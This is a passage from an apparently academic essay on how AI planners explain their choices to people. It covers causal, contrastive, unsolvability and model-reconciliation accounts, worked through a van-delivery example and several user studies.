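When a listener is unsure of the causal model, Halpern and Pearl let an explanation have two parts, a statement about how causes work and a fact. The recital, "FF goes by the estimate, and A had the lower one," fits this form. FF loads A in all five situations, so EX1 holds. In the two situations where both parts of the recital are true, the lower estimate causes the choice of A. Without the first part, the fleet-list situations would break EX2, so neither part is superfluous. The newcomer also doesn't already know that A has the lower estimate, because A does not have it in the last situation.

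The recital therefore meets all four conditions. The newcomer even learns from it that FF does not use the fleet list and that B must have some disadvantage. But both of the first two situations remain possible, so the newcomer still can't tell whether to apply for a permit. The definition excludes the recital only when the listener already knows FF's method, and many people who question planners don't. An answer can be new to the questioner and describe a real cause without being the answer they want.

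Halpern and Pearl noticed that their definition can be too easy to satisfy. In one example, a television has sound but no picture. The only cause the viewer knows of is a faulty picture tube, but sometimes the picture disappears for no known reason. In their model, the missing picture has no full explanation, but adding a variable for the unknown cause gives it one. They compared this to explaining events by gods, or illnesses by the name doctors give to a cluster of symptoms.

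The definition is also too strict with the newcomer's better answer. "B is over the limit" fails EX2 by itself, because in the third situation B is over the limit but FF took A from the list. To pass, the answer would have to include a statement that FF takes obstacles into account. Most listeners would infer this, since the weight limit would be strange to mention if FF had ignored it.

### When a known fact is the best answer

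*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) bases its objections to Halpern and Pearl on inferences of this kind. In one example, a house has burned down. Bob knows that it had a thatched roof and that there had been a drought, but he doesn't know whether thatched roofs or droughts cause fires. In fact, only the roof mattered. The best answer to why the house burned down is "because the roof was thatched", but this fails EX4 because Bob already knew about the roof. It also fails EX2 because he considers it possible that only the drought mattered.

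Bob learns that the roof was the cause. Harding and colleagues therefore considered a weaker version of EX4, which requires only that the listener think it possible that *X* = *x* is not a cause of the fact. The answer about the roof satisfies this version, but another case is a counterexample to it.

Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is at least part of the reason, but he wonders whether Charlie is also cross because Bob forgot his birthday the week before. When Charlie leaves the room, Bob asks Alice, who says, "Because you were late." Bob already knew that this was a cause, so the answer fails even the weaker condition. Yet it tells him what he wanted to find out, because Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered.

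A dispatcher can be in the same position if they know that B's weight counted against it but suspect that roadworks on the ring road also played a part. The answer "Because B is over the limit" then gives a cause the dispatcher already knew, and suggests that the roadworks made no difference.

A third case concerns EX3, which bans superfluous detail. Bob comes home to find some of his milk gone and asks Alice why. He knows that one or both of his other housemates, Charlie and Dana, must have taken it. In fact both did, and either could have caused the loss alone. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, each of them is a complete explanation, so naming both is superfluous. But Bob wants to know whom to confront, so naming both is the better answer.

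In the van task, B might be both over the weight limit and without a permit. A dispatcher deciding whether to buy a permit for B only needs to know about the weight, because no permit would help. A dispatcher thinking of replacing B with a lighter van needs to know about both problems, or the new van may also arrive at the bridge without a permit.

The force of these cases depends partly on what one expects from a definition. Halpern and Pearl could reply that Bob's real explanation is the hidden information, such as "thatched roofs cause fires", and that this was new to him. Harding and colleagues agree that the hidden information is what matters. But then a theory of explanation needs an account of how listeners extract it from the words, and the four conditions do not provide one.

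### Choosing what helps the listener decide

The alternative keeps only two of Halpern and Pearl's requirements. The fact being explained must be true, and the answer must name an actual cause of it. Everything else is supposed to follow from how people talk to each other, which the model represents in three steps.

It starts with a listener who takes words literally. "*Y* because *X*" is true in a situation if *X* is an actual cause of *Y* there. The literal listener discards the situations in which it is false and keeps the others in their original proportions. Next comes a speaker, who knows the real situation and picks the answer that would lead the literal listener to the best choice, after subtracting the effort of saying and understanding it. Finally, a more sophisticated listener asks why the speaker picked that answer:

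P(situation | answer) ∝ Prior(situation) × P(speaker gives answer | situation)

In the story of the late meeting, Bob has to decide whether to apologise only for being late or also for the birthday. Harding and colleagues give the right apology a reward of 1 and the wrong one a reward of −1. Bob initially thinks the two explanations of Charlie's mood are equally likely, so without an answer he can only guess, and his average reward is 0. "Because you were late" would not help a literal listener, because it is true either way. But a speaker who knew that the birthday mattered would have mentioned it. Bob can therefore conclude that it did not matter, apologise only for being late and receive a reward of 1.

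The milk case shows when a longer answer is worthwhile. With the paper's payoffs, a literal listener who hears only about Charlie can't decide between confronting Charlie and confronting both, and gets an average of 0.5. Hearing both names raises this to 1, so Alice should name both unless the extra effort exceeds 0.5. The preference for short answers comes from the effort they save, so it no longer holds when the added details are worth more than that effort.

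The model also gives a better result for the newcomer at the depot. "Because A had the lower estimate" is true in the first two situations in the table, where FF goes by the estimate. "Because B is over the limit" is true only in the first, since in the third the limit had no effect on the choice. The newcomer can therefore identify the real situation from the second answer alone, and so knows whether to buy a permit and that FF is not simply working through the fleet list.

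Two explanations can be equally informative but not equally useful. Suppose the roof and the drought were both necessary for the fire, and Bob, who has a thatched roof of his own, is wondering whether to replace it. Learning of either cause would rule out one of the four causal structures he considers possible, so the two answers are equally informative, but only the one about the roof helps him decide.

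Harding and colleagues also appeal to usefulness in responding to van Fraassen's problem of relevance. Van Fraassen borrowed an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson about a death on the road. A physician attributes the death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen took this to show that the relation between an explanation and the fact it explains varies with context. Harding and colleagues think the relation is always causal, and that the speakers select different causes because they have different audiences. If the physician had witnessed the crash and a court asked whether the driver was distracted, describing internal injuries would be unhelpful.

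On this view, an explanation is relevant if it names a cause that bears on the listener's decision. The bridge's railings are irrelevant because they are not a cause, and FF's scores are irrelevant because they do not help the dispatcher decide anything. This test is more definite than van Fraassen's, but the speaker must know or guess what the listener is deciding.

For cases where the speaker has no idea, Harding and colleagues propose a general substitute. They imagine that the listener will change one variable to try to reverse the fact in question, and will score a point if this works. Suppose a fire needs both a thatched roof and a drought, droughts occur 60% of the time, and 10% of roofs are thatched. Changing the roof works whenever there is a drought, which is 60% of cases, while ending the drought works only when the roof is thatched, which is 10%. The speaker should therefore mention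 the roof. Experiments have found that people do tend to cite the rarer of two causes when both are necessary.

In the van task, however, this substitute favours the recital. Changing the estimate always reverses FF's choice, while removing the weight limit reverses it only if B has a permit. The estimate is therefore the best variable to change for a programmer who can edit FF, but that is useless to a dispatcher who can't. The substitute must include only changes the listener can make, so the speaker still has to know something about the listener.

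The model also requires every situation the listener considers to contain the same variables, a limitation its creators acknowledge. Someone who has never heard of bridge permits cannot be unsure whether B has one, yet explanations are often most useful when they introduce a factor the listener had not considered.

Much of the claim by Fox and colleagues holds in this account. The value of an answer depends on what the questioner does not know, and Harding and colleagues show that unknown causes are usually the better ones to mention. If Bob already knows that the drought contributed to the fire, hearing it again won't help him, but hearing about the roof will. However, the missing knowledge may be something the listener infers from the speaker's choice of fact rather than the fact itself, and it has to matter to something the listener is trying to do.

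### When the system does not have the knowledge

Fox and colleagues add that the questioner wants knowledge that he or she "believes must be available to the system". *An approach to why-questions* (Koura, 1988) likewise treats why-questions as requests for knowledge, and there is little point in requesting knowledge from someone who doesn't have it.

People sometimes ask questions to test what the answerer knows. The philosopher John Searle distinguished real questions, which request information, from exam questions, which request a display of knowledge. The drilling crews mentioned earlier were asking something like exam questions when they questioned a planner to check its model. A dispatcher who knows that engineers strengthened the bridge last week might ask "Why A?" for the same reason. If the planner replies "B is over the limit", the dispatcher learns that its model is out of date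 and has information the planner lacks. The claim can cover such cases only if the knowledge the questioner lacks may be about the system itself.

Even a sincere question may rest on a belief that is only partly true. In Fox and colleagues' example planning problem, two rovers collect samples and take a picture. When the researchers prevented the first rover from sampling a rock, the planner gave all the work to the second. A person might well ask why. By adding restrictions and running the planner again, the researchers could establish only that it found no plan in which the first rover achieved any other goal. They supplied the reason themselves. The first rover could not reach the soil sample, and the second carried the only suitable camera. Both facts were in the task description, but the planner's output did not identify them as the reason.

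"Available to the system" can therefore mean that the program has stored the answer, that it could calculate the answer, or merely that the answer follows from its model. FF never calculated the cost of sending B by the ring road, but it could if asked.

Other questions, such as why the bridge has a weight limit, have answers that the system has no access to, and the honest reply is to say so and suggest asking the engineers. Van Fraassen distinguished such questions from faulty ones. In his theory, a why-question presupposes that its topic is true, that the alternatives are false and that some relevant reason exists. The question can properly arise as long as the people involved accept the first two and have no grounds to deny the third, even if none of them knows the answer.

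If the third presupposition is false, the proper response is to correct it. When both vans can use the bridge and FF takes whichever it tries first, a dispatcher who asks what was wrong with B is wrongly assuming that something was. Replying that the two vans were equally good corrects that mistake, although it doesn't give the reason the dispatcher asked for. Citing some small point in A's favour would leave the dispatcher believing that something was wrong with B.

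The greatest risk comes from what the system leaves out. Bob could learn from Alice's silence about the birthday only because she knew whether it mattered. If she had never heard about the birthday, he would have drawn the same conclusion from "because you were late" without any basis.

A planner whose model contains weight limits but no permits is in Alice's position but lacks her knowledge. It truthfully replies that B is over the limit. The dispatcher assumes that it would have mentioned any other obstacle, buys a lighter van and sends it to the bridge, where a guard turns it back because it has no permit. To prevent this, the planner would have to add that its model has no information about permits, which it can do only if its designers have recorded what they left out.

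## Why this rather than that

A planner rarely has information about what the person questioning it has to decide, but the question provides some evidence. A dispatcher who asks "Why A rather than B?" has thought of using B and sees nothing wrong with it. Contrastive questions like this one compare what the system did with an alternative, which philosophers call the foil.

People often leave the foil, the alternative they have in mind, unstated. In a story Krarup and colleagues retell, someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied, "That's where the money is." Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton as saying that every why-question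 contains an implicit "rather than".

"Why did you load the parcel into A?" has at least three possible foils, and each calls for different facts.

| Foil | Facts that answer the question |
| --- | --- |
| Loading it into B | B is too heavy for the bridge, and the ring road is longer |
| Driving A over the bridge empty | A would have to come back for the parcel |
| Leaving the parcel at the depot | The customer is waiting for it |

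The system can therefore use the foil to infer something about the questioner's knowledge state, the set of situations they consider possible. A dispatcher who proposes B probably thinks that B might do the job about as well as A. That would be true if B could use the bridge, or if the ring road were much shorter. The dispatcher doesn't know the facts that rule those situations out. Someone who asks why the parcel couldn't stay at the depot has apparently not heard about the customer, and telling them about the weight limit would not help.

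The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, one should cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the second. A is light enough for the bridge and B is not, so A's weight qualifies. The customer's order is also a cause of loading A, but it would equally have been a cause of loading B, so it does not qualify. Lipton thought this made contrastive questions easier to answer than plain ones, because the answer need not include the whole causal history.

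In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) uses the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind, to select which parts of an explanation to give. BDI agents are programs whose designers describe their behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card and gets coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including the absence of Ann, a colleague with coffee in her office, and the agent's preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. If the questioner asks why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer keeps only two parts, that the agent had a card and that it preferred to use its own. When the questioner names no foil, the method keeps every part that is relevant to at least one alternative open at that point, so the answer is longer. Participants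 in Winikoff's experiment showed some preference for the contrastive explanations.

It is less clear how often people have a definite foil in mind. Krarup and colleagues classed 151 of the 168 questions they collected, about 90%, as contrastive. But in the largest group, with 75 questions, the foil is that the action does not happen ("Why is action A used in the plan, rather than not being used?"). Anyone can add "rather than not" to any why-question, so the 35 questions that the researchers classed as comparing one action with another are better evidence of a definite foil.

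### The rovers and the rock

Fox and colleagues used the rover problem mentioned earlier to show how a planner might respond to a foil. The two rovers have to collect data about a rock at Waypoint0 and soil at Waypoint2, photograph an object, and send everything to a lander. In the original plan, Rover0 samples the rock and sends the data. Rover1 takes the photograph, drives to the soil, samples it, and sends the photograph and the soil data. The plan has a makespan of 53.003.

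Someone might ask, "Why did you use Rover0 to take the rock sample at waypoint0?" One possible answer is that Rover0 needs the sample to send the data later. Fox and colleagues called this answer naive because the plan is short enough for anyone to see that. Only Rover0 and Rover1 could have taken the sample, so Fox and colleagues interpreted the question as "Why didn't Rover1 take it?"

When the planner ran again without Rover0's rock-sampling action, it assigned everything to Rover1, and the makespan rose to 63.006. The explanation could therefore be that not using Rover0 for the rock leads to a worse plan.

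The planner's reply doesn't include the reason the new plan takes longer. In the original plan, Rover0 sends the rock data while Rover1 is driving to the soil. In the new plan, Rover1 has to send the rock data after the photograph and the soil data, which adds ten units of time.

The reply also doesn't explain why Rover0 has nothing to do in the new plan. Fox and colleagues imagined the person then asking, "Why does Rover1 do everything?" They changed the task again so that Rover0 had to perform at least one action. The planner sent Rover0 to Waypoint0, where it did nothing, and left the rest of the plan unchanged. The new plan had the same makespan but one more action.

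They then required Rover0 to perform an action that achieved one of the goals, still without sampling the rock. This time the planner found no plan, and the best answer it could give was to report that failure.

In the task model, Rover0 cannot reach the soil at Waypoint2, and only Rover1 carries the right camera, so the rock is the only job Rover0 can take over from Rover1. Taking it over saves ten units of time. This explanation would have been a good answer to the original question.

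The three extra runs of the planner each used a different foil. In the first, Rover1 samples the rock; in the second, Rover0 does something else; and in the third, Rover0 does something else that is useful. The researchers could see from each result what would happen if the foil were true, but they had to work out why themselves.

### Planning under the questioner's constraint

Fox and colleagues described a general procedure for answering questions of this kind. The system follows its plan up to the point where the person disagrees, performs the action the person prefers, and plans again from there. Krarup and colleagues developed this into a method for seven types of question, including those about the order and timing of actions.

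The system turns the question into a constraint φ and adds it to the task Π. Every plan for the restricted task, Π × φ, is a plan for Π that satisfies φ. The system solves the restricted task and shows the person the new plan beside the original. The person can then accept either plan or add another constraint.

The constraints are written as preconditions, effects and goals. To force an action into the plan, the system gives it a new effect, such as "B has delivered", and adds that fact to the goal. To keep an action out, the system puts the fact "not yet done" into both the starting state and the goal, and makes the action delete it, so any plan that uses the action misses the goal. The system can use the same planner as before because the constraint is part of the task, and the answers never concern the planner's internal steps.

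Sometimes the second plan alone reveals the reason. In the researchers' warehouse example, a robot called Tom finishes preparing the shelves and then drives to another shelf, apparently for no purpose. Forbidding that drive increases the makespan from 20.003 to 23.502. The new plan shows that without the drive, Tom would be standing where a second robot, Jerry, needs to deliver a pallet.

The extra planning is usually quick. The median increase in planning time was under four seconds on each of 12 benchmark problems, although the planner failed to solve 86 of the 840 restricted tasks within the time limit.

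Some of the constraints led to better plans. One randomly generated constraint reduced the makespan in a crate-stacking problem from about 256 to 171. Adding a constraint cannot improve the best possible plan, so the planner must have missed a better one the first time. If a dispatcher's question leads to a better plan in this way, the true answer is that the planner had no good reason to reject the alternative.

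### When the planner undoes the suggestion

A constraint can match a question's wording but not its meaning. Suppose the system turns "Why not B?" into the constraint "load the parcel into B first". The lowest-cost plan is then to load B, unload it, load A, cross the bridge and unload, at a cost of 5. The system would report to the dispatcher that the alternative costs 5 instead of 3, but B never leaves the depot in this plan. If the constraint is that B must make the delivery, the lowest-cost plan costs 6.

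Fox and colleagues anticipated this problem and considered forbidding the planner to return to the state in which the person intervened. This works in the van task. Taking the parcel out of B at the depot would restore the starting state, so the planner has to find another plan, and the lowest-cost one left is for B to deliver, at a cost of 6.

But they pointed out that a planner can still return to its original plan after a few extra steps. If the ring road had forty legs, B would need 42 steps to deliver the parcel. Instead, B could carry the parcel one leg along the ring road and unload it there, and A could fetch it, drive back, cross the bridge and deliver it. This plan takes 8 steps and never returns to the starting state, but A still makes the delivery.

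Krarup and colleagues tried requiring the suggested action to contribute to a goal. Their program marks the facts that the action makes true, then any facts that later actions make true using marked facts. At least one goal must be marked by the end. They tested this on a question about why Tom did not prepare a particular shelf. In the resulting plan, Tom prepared the shelf, put a pallet on it, immediately picked the pallet up again and carried on, which was enough for preparing the shelf to count as contributing to the delivery.

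The van plan of cost 5 would pass the same test. Loading the parcel into B makes it possible to unload it, and unloading it puts it back on the depot floor, where it must be before it can be loaded into A. A stricter test rejects a plan if it would still work after deleting some group of actions that includes the suggested one. The van plan fails this test because it still works without loading and unloading B. The lowest-cost plan that passes has B deliver the parcel, at a cost of 6. Krarup and colleagues thought that applying this test automatically would probably require a long search.

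They also doubted that people always want their suggestion to serve a goal. Someone may ask about an extra action only to learn whether the schedule has room for it. The system still has to infer from the question what the person would consider a fair test of the alternative.

### Why a higher cost is not a reason

Even when the constraint is right, the result is only a comparison. "Using B would cost 6 instead of 3" may be enough for a dispatcher who knows about the weight limit but has never added up the cost of the ring road. For a dispatcher who doesn't know why B can't use the bridge, the figure has the same defect as FF's scores, because it would be 6 whatever the obstacle was.

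The dispatcher can see from the alternative plan both its cost and that B goes by the ring road, and might then ask, "Why doesn't B take the bridge?" But if the system forces B onto the bridge, the planner finds no plan, and the dispatcher learns only that it is impossible.

Krarup and colleagues asked ten users of their system what they expected from a good explanation. One wanted to see "the logic behind the reason" for an action, and another wanted "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else". Both found these reasons missing from the system's comparisons, which highlighted every difference between the plans.

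### Removing one detail at a time

Some of the same researchers later looked for a way to find the reason automatically. In *Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2024), they assumed that "because of the constraint" does not helpfully explain why a constrained plan is worse, so the explanation has to come from some other part of the task.

Their method uses abstractions, which are versions of the task with one detail removed, such as a precondition or the time an action takes. Every plan for the original task still works in the abstraction, and other plans may work too. The program removes the same detail from the original task and from the one with the foil forced in, then solves both again. If the two plans now have the same cost, the detail was a cause of the difference between them. The earlier check on FF, making B light enough for the bridge and running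 the planner again, was the same kind of test.

Two later papers from 2026 added measures of how well a detail explains the difference. Let *C* be the cost of the original plan and *F* the cost of the plan with the foil. Let *C*′ and *F*′ be the costs after removing the detail. Then:

convergence = 1 − |*F*′ − *C*′| / |*F* − *C*|

perturbation = |*C*′ − *C*| / *C*

Convergence is the share of the difference that disappears. Perturbation measures how much the change affects the original plan, which should ideally stay the same. If the foil makes the task impossible, *F* is set higher than the cost of any plan.

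In the van task, *C* is 3 and *F*, the cost when B must deliver, is 6. Removing various details has the following effects.

| Detail removed | *C*′ | *F*′ | Convergence | Perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The weight limit | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The cost of driving | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| The cost of one leg of the ring road | 3 | 5 | 1/3 | 0 |
| The cost of loading | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1/3 |

Without the weight limit, B is as good as A and the original plan's cost stays the same, so the limit is the best explanation in the table. Making driving free also removes the whole difference, but it changes the cost of A's trip too. An answer based on it, such as "B's plan is worse because driving costs money", is true but not specific to B. One leg of the ring road accounts for a third of the difference. Loading costs the same for either van, so it explains none of the difference.

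Sometimes the program has to remove two details together. If B is too heavy and lacks a permit, removing only one obstacle leaves B on the ring road, with a convergence of 0, while removing both gives a convergence of 1. The method would therefore report both obstacles, whereas either one would be enough under Halpern and Pearl's definition.

Perfect scores do not guarantee a sensible explanation. In one task from the 2024 paper, a single driver must deliver meat and cereals. The meat spoils after 22 minutes unless refrigerated, and the planner chooses a refrigerated truck and a route that takes 25 minutes. If the driver has to use the ordinary truck, the meat must go first, and the trip takes 35 minutes. Krarup and colleagues' program tried 585 combinations of details and found 489 that removed the difference, eight of which counted as optimal.

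One of the eight was the time when the meat spoils, which is what most people would mention. But the first one the program found was the fact that records which truck the goods are in. Without that fact, the refrigerated truck could stay at the depot and keep the meat fresh while the ordinary truck drove away with it. Removing the fact makes the two plans equally fast, but nobody would give it as the reason for choosing the refrigerated truck.

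### How people explain the difference

Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, studied which details people choose when they explain. Each of the 20 participants read about four tasks and saw the best plan for each. They then explained why each of two constraints per task made the plan worse or the task impossible, giving 160 explanations in total.

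The researchers' categories included causal and descriptive explanations. The explanation "Because more steps are involved as two instruments are being used" is descriptive, since it describes how the plans differ but not why the second instrument was necessary. A causal explanation of the same plan included the fact that one instrument could take only one of the two types of image. Of the 160 explanations, 123 were causal and 37 descriptive.

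The researchers then matched the explanations with abstractions. When a participant mentioned a condition or the duration of an action, the researchers removed it from the task and measured the effect. They found 265 abstractions in total, and 151 explanations contained at least one.

| Effect of removing the detail | Abstractions |
| --- | --- |
| Removes the whole difference, original plan's cost unchanged | 127 |
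| Removes the whole difference, original plan's cost changes | 32 |
| Removes part of the difference | 58 |
| Has no effect on the difference | 48 |

60% of the abstractions were fully convergent, and 80% of those had no perturbation. This supports using the two measures to choose among explanations. The finding that people use abstractions at all is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants were bound to mention some feature of the task, and the researchers counted a feature as an abstraction even when the explanation was descriptive.

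The 48 irrelevant details show that a program could give false reasons if it copied people's explanations too closely. In a task about a satellite, several participants blamed the delay on the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument. The satellite could do this during other actions, so it did not add to the delay.

Others gave only part of the reason. In one question, a large unrefrigerated truck could not deliver the meat in time, and 16 explanations mentioned that it was too heavy for a bridge. Without the weight limit, the delivery would have been possible but would still have taken longer than the original plan, because the truck had no refrigeration.

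The researchers had also expected each explanation to correspond to a single abstraction, but the data did not support this. Of the 151 explanations, only 71 contained exactly one abstraction, while 43 contained two, 30 contained three and seven contained more (p = 0.26). The researchers still recommended that explanations be minimal.

The percentages are rough because the study had 20 participants and four tasks. In their statistical tests, the researchers treated the 160 explanations as independent, although each person wrote eight, and compared most results with an arbitrary baseline of 50%. They described the study as exploratory and left proper tests of their hypotheses to later work.

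A companion paper, *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026), uses the findings to speed up the search. The new program considers each combination of details only once, whereas the original tried each one in every possible order, even though the order doesn't affect the result. If removing the weight limit is enough, the new program also skips every larger combination that includes the weight limit, because removing more details can only disturb the original plan further.

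The new program can also try promising details first. The fastest of three heuristics gave priority to abstractions whose plans shared the most actions with the original plan. With this heuristic, the program took an average of 218 seconds to find a detail that removed the whole difference, compared with 323 seconds without a heuristic. It took 327 seconds to find the first detail that also left the original plan's cost unchanged, compared with 429. These times are long for a conversation. The program spends most of the time solving the altered tasks, and a better search order can only partly avoid that work.

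The constraints in these tests were random and did not come from people's questions. The paper also presents the study's hypothesis about single causes as a finding, stating that people "tend to use fewer abstractions". Krarup and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation: explanations that resemble the ones people give may not satisfy the people who receive them, and no one had yet tested the program's output on users.

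### When there is no plan

The question "Why can't you do that?" is easy to answer when it concerns a single action. If the dispatcher asks why B can't drive over the bridge now, the system can check the action's preconditions and report that B is not light enough. Existing software for checking plans does this. The question is harder when each action is available or unavailable for a plain reason, but no sequence of actions reaches the goal.

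Fox and colleagues suggested starting with model checkers, programs that determine whether a system can ever enter a forbidden state. An engineer can set a planning task's goal as the forbidden state. Any route the checker finds to that state is a plan, and if it proves the state unreachable, no plan exists. But they added that proving that no plan exists "is not yet explaining" why.

The van task shows the difference even when the proof is short. Suppose A is in the garage and the ring road is closed. B is too heavy for the bridge, so it cannot leave the depot. The only possible actions are loading the parcel into B and unloading it, so only two states are reachable. The parcel is not at the customer's address in either state. A dispatcher could check this proof in seconds and still not know what stops B from leaving.

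*Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that researchers had designed certificates of unsolvability for machines to verify rather than for people to understand. In the paper's example, a woman asks for one taxi to collect her and three friends, and the service says this is impossible and recommends two taxis. She needs to know that a new city rule limits each taxi to two passengers.

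Their method looks for a subgoal that every plan would have to achieve but that the system cannot. An impossible task has no plans to examine, so the program uses an abstraction, a simplified version of the task that does have plans. In the van task, it could remove the weight limit. Every plan then requires the parcel to be in B and, later, B to be at the customer's address. The program puts the weight limit back and checks these subgoals in order. Loading the parcel into B is still possible, but B can no longer reach the customer. The explanation is that B has to reach the customer but is too heavy for the only open road.

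*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) applies a related idea to systems that combine discrete actions with continuous change. Its method searches for waypoints that every plan would have to pass through.

Sreedharan and colleagues used a dialogue about moving a package to test which kinds of explanation people prefer. In one experiment, 39 people with usable answers chose among three explanations of why a suggested plan would not work. About 95% chose one of the two that named the unreachable subgoal rather than the one that listed three failed plans. In another experiment, with 60 people, about 75% chose an explanation that named the subgoal over one that only showed how a single plan failed. In both experiments, two of the three options named the subgoal, so random choices would have produced about 67%, which makes the first result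 much stronger evidence than the second.

A task may be unsolvable because of its combination of goals rather than any single obstacle. Suppose two parcels must reach the customer within 30 minutes, and every action takes ten minutes. A can load, carry and unload one parcel in that time but not both. Fouilhé and colleagues' assistant answers "Why is the task unsolvable?" by listing such conflicts between goals. It answers a separate question, "How can I make the task solvable?", by listing goals the user could give up. Here the user could allow either parcel to arrive late.

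With A in the garage and the ring road closed, there are also several ways to make the delivery possible. The garage could release A, someone could reopen the road, or engineers could strengthen the bridge. Other researchers have written programs that find such changes to the starting state, which they call excuses. An excuse is useful to a dispatcher who can ask the garage to release A. Sreedharan and colleagues objected that excuses do not intuitively explain why the task is impossible.

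Their own method chooses facts according to what the questioner might not know. Someone who expected a plan to exist must be unaware of at least one of the three obstacles, because any two of them alone would still leave a way to deliver the parcel. If the system has no information about which one the dispatcher has missed, it has to mention all three. If it has information that the dispatcher has heard about the garage and the road closure, it can mention only the weight limit.

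## When the questioner has the task wrong

A planner can leave out what the dispatcher already knows only if it has some record of what the dispatcher believes. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues proposed that this record should be a second task model, an estimate of the questioner's model written in the same language as the planner's own. In what they called model reconciliation, the planner explains a plan by correcting the questioner's model until the plan makes sense in that model too. They called justifying a plan from the planner's model alone a "soliloquy", because the listener may have a different model.

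Suppose van A is away for the day, as everyone at the depot knows. The planner loads the parcel into B and sends it round the ring road, at a cost of 6. The dispatcher has never heard of the weight limit and expected B to cross the bridge, at a cost of 3. The dispatcher has also missed a new rule that vans may only load parcels with a label. This parcel has one, so the rule makes no difference to the delivery. The two models therefore differ in two facts, both of them preconditions that the dispatcher's model lacks:

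- A van must be light enough to drive over the bridge.
- A parcel must have a label before anyone can load it.

The planner only needs to mention the weight limit.

### Complete and minimal explanations

In this approach an explanation is a set of corrections, *E*, to the questioner's model, *M*. Each correction must bring *M* into line with the planner's own model. An explanation of a plan π is complete if π is then the best plan in the questioner's model, or equal best:

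cost of π in (*M* + *E*) = lowest cost of any plan in (*M* + *E*)

A plan has infinite cost in any model where it would not work. A minimal explanation is a complete explanation with as few corrections as possible. The van task has four possibilities.

| Corrections | Cost of the planner's plan in the dispatcher's model | Lowest cost of any plan there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 3 |
| The label rule | 6 | 3 |
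| The weight limit | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

Correcting the weight limit is a complete explanation by itself, and it is minimal because making no correction would leave the plan unexplained. The dispatcher doesn't have to name an alternative plan for comparison, since no other plan is cheaper after the correction.

Chakraborti and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. A list of every difference between the models is always complete but can be very long. A list of only the differences that concern actions in the plan is shorter but can contain the wrong ones. In the van task, it would include the label rule, because the plan includes loading, and leave out the weight limit, because the plan never uses the bridge.

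### Searching through models

To find a minimal explanation, the program searches through versions of the questioner's model much as a planner searches through states. It starts with the uncorrected model. At each step it takes the version with the fewest corrections, finds the lowest-cost plan in it and checks whether that plan has the same cost as π. If so, it stops and returns the corrections. If not, it makes a new version for each remaining difference, with that difference corrected, and repeats the process. Because it tries smaller sets of corrections first, the first set that works is minimal.

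The dispatcher's uncorrected model fails the test. The program then tries correcting the label rule and the weight limit, in some order, and stops at the weight limit. To save time, it first tries corrections to actions in π or in the plan that currently looks optimal. If the dispatcher were also wrong about how to repair a van, the program would leave that correction for later.

The search is slow because each test requires solving a planning task, and *n* differences produce 2ⁿ possible versions. Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search by deleting random preconditions and effects from a model to represent a mistaken person. On one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. The share of differences that had to be explained to the listener depended on the task. In four rover problems with ten differences, one or two corrections were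 enough, whereas in four package-delivery problems with five differences, the minimal explanation contained four or all five.

A minimal explanation can also fail when the questioner later learns more about the task. Chakraborti and colleagues described a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking the arm automatically makes the robot crouch, but the operator knows none of this and wonders why the robot tucks its arm. It is a complete explanation to say that the robot must tuck its arm to move. If the operator later learns that the robot must also crouch, however, the plan looks wrong again because it has no separate action for crouching. A longer explanation avoids this by saying that the robot must crouch to move and that tucking the arm makes it crouch. Chakraborti and colleagues called such explanations monotonic, meaning that no further correction can invalidate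 them.

There may also be several minimal explanations. If B also lacked a permit, and the dispatcher knew nothing about permits, either obstacle would be a complete explanation by itself, and the program might return the less useful one. Chakraborti and colleagues reported in a 2020 survey that users value formally equivalent corrections differently. The search can account for these preferences if someone gives each correction a weight, but the weights have to come from outside the two models.

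### How people explain and judge plans

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the approach on people in a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot is inside a damaged building, and its commander is outside with the old floor plan. Rubble has blocked some routes and collapsed walls have opened others, so the robot's best route can look absurd on the commander's map.

In the first study, participants played the robot. For each of 12 plans, they saw the true map, the plan and their teammate's outdated map, and marked corrections on the outdated map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and the best available. The 12 participants with no further instructions mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another ten had to use as little information as they could, and most of their explanations were minimal. People can evidently give minimal explanations, but here they did so mainly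 when asked. Marking everything was easy because the maps had few differences and there was no time limit.

The study is weaker evidence that people naturally explain by correcting models. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged in the published version that they primed participants to annotate the map. Many participants still added written remarks, some of which compared the plan's cost with that of a particular alternative. They were also more confident that the map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

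In the second study, 27 people played the commander in a game with 12 maps. They judged whether the robot's route was the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked usually judged correctly, and most participants agreed that the explanations were helpful. But the study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't measure how much they helped.

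Participants also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the robot's route was already the best on their own map. There was nothing to correct, so the explanation they received was empty. Chakraborti and colleagues attributed these requests partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of comparing routes. Their definitions assume that the questioner can find the best plan in any model as well as the planner can, so they don't cover the dispatcher who knows every road but has not added up the cost of B's trip.

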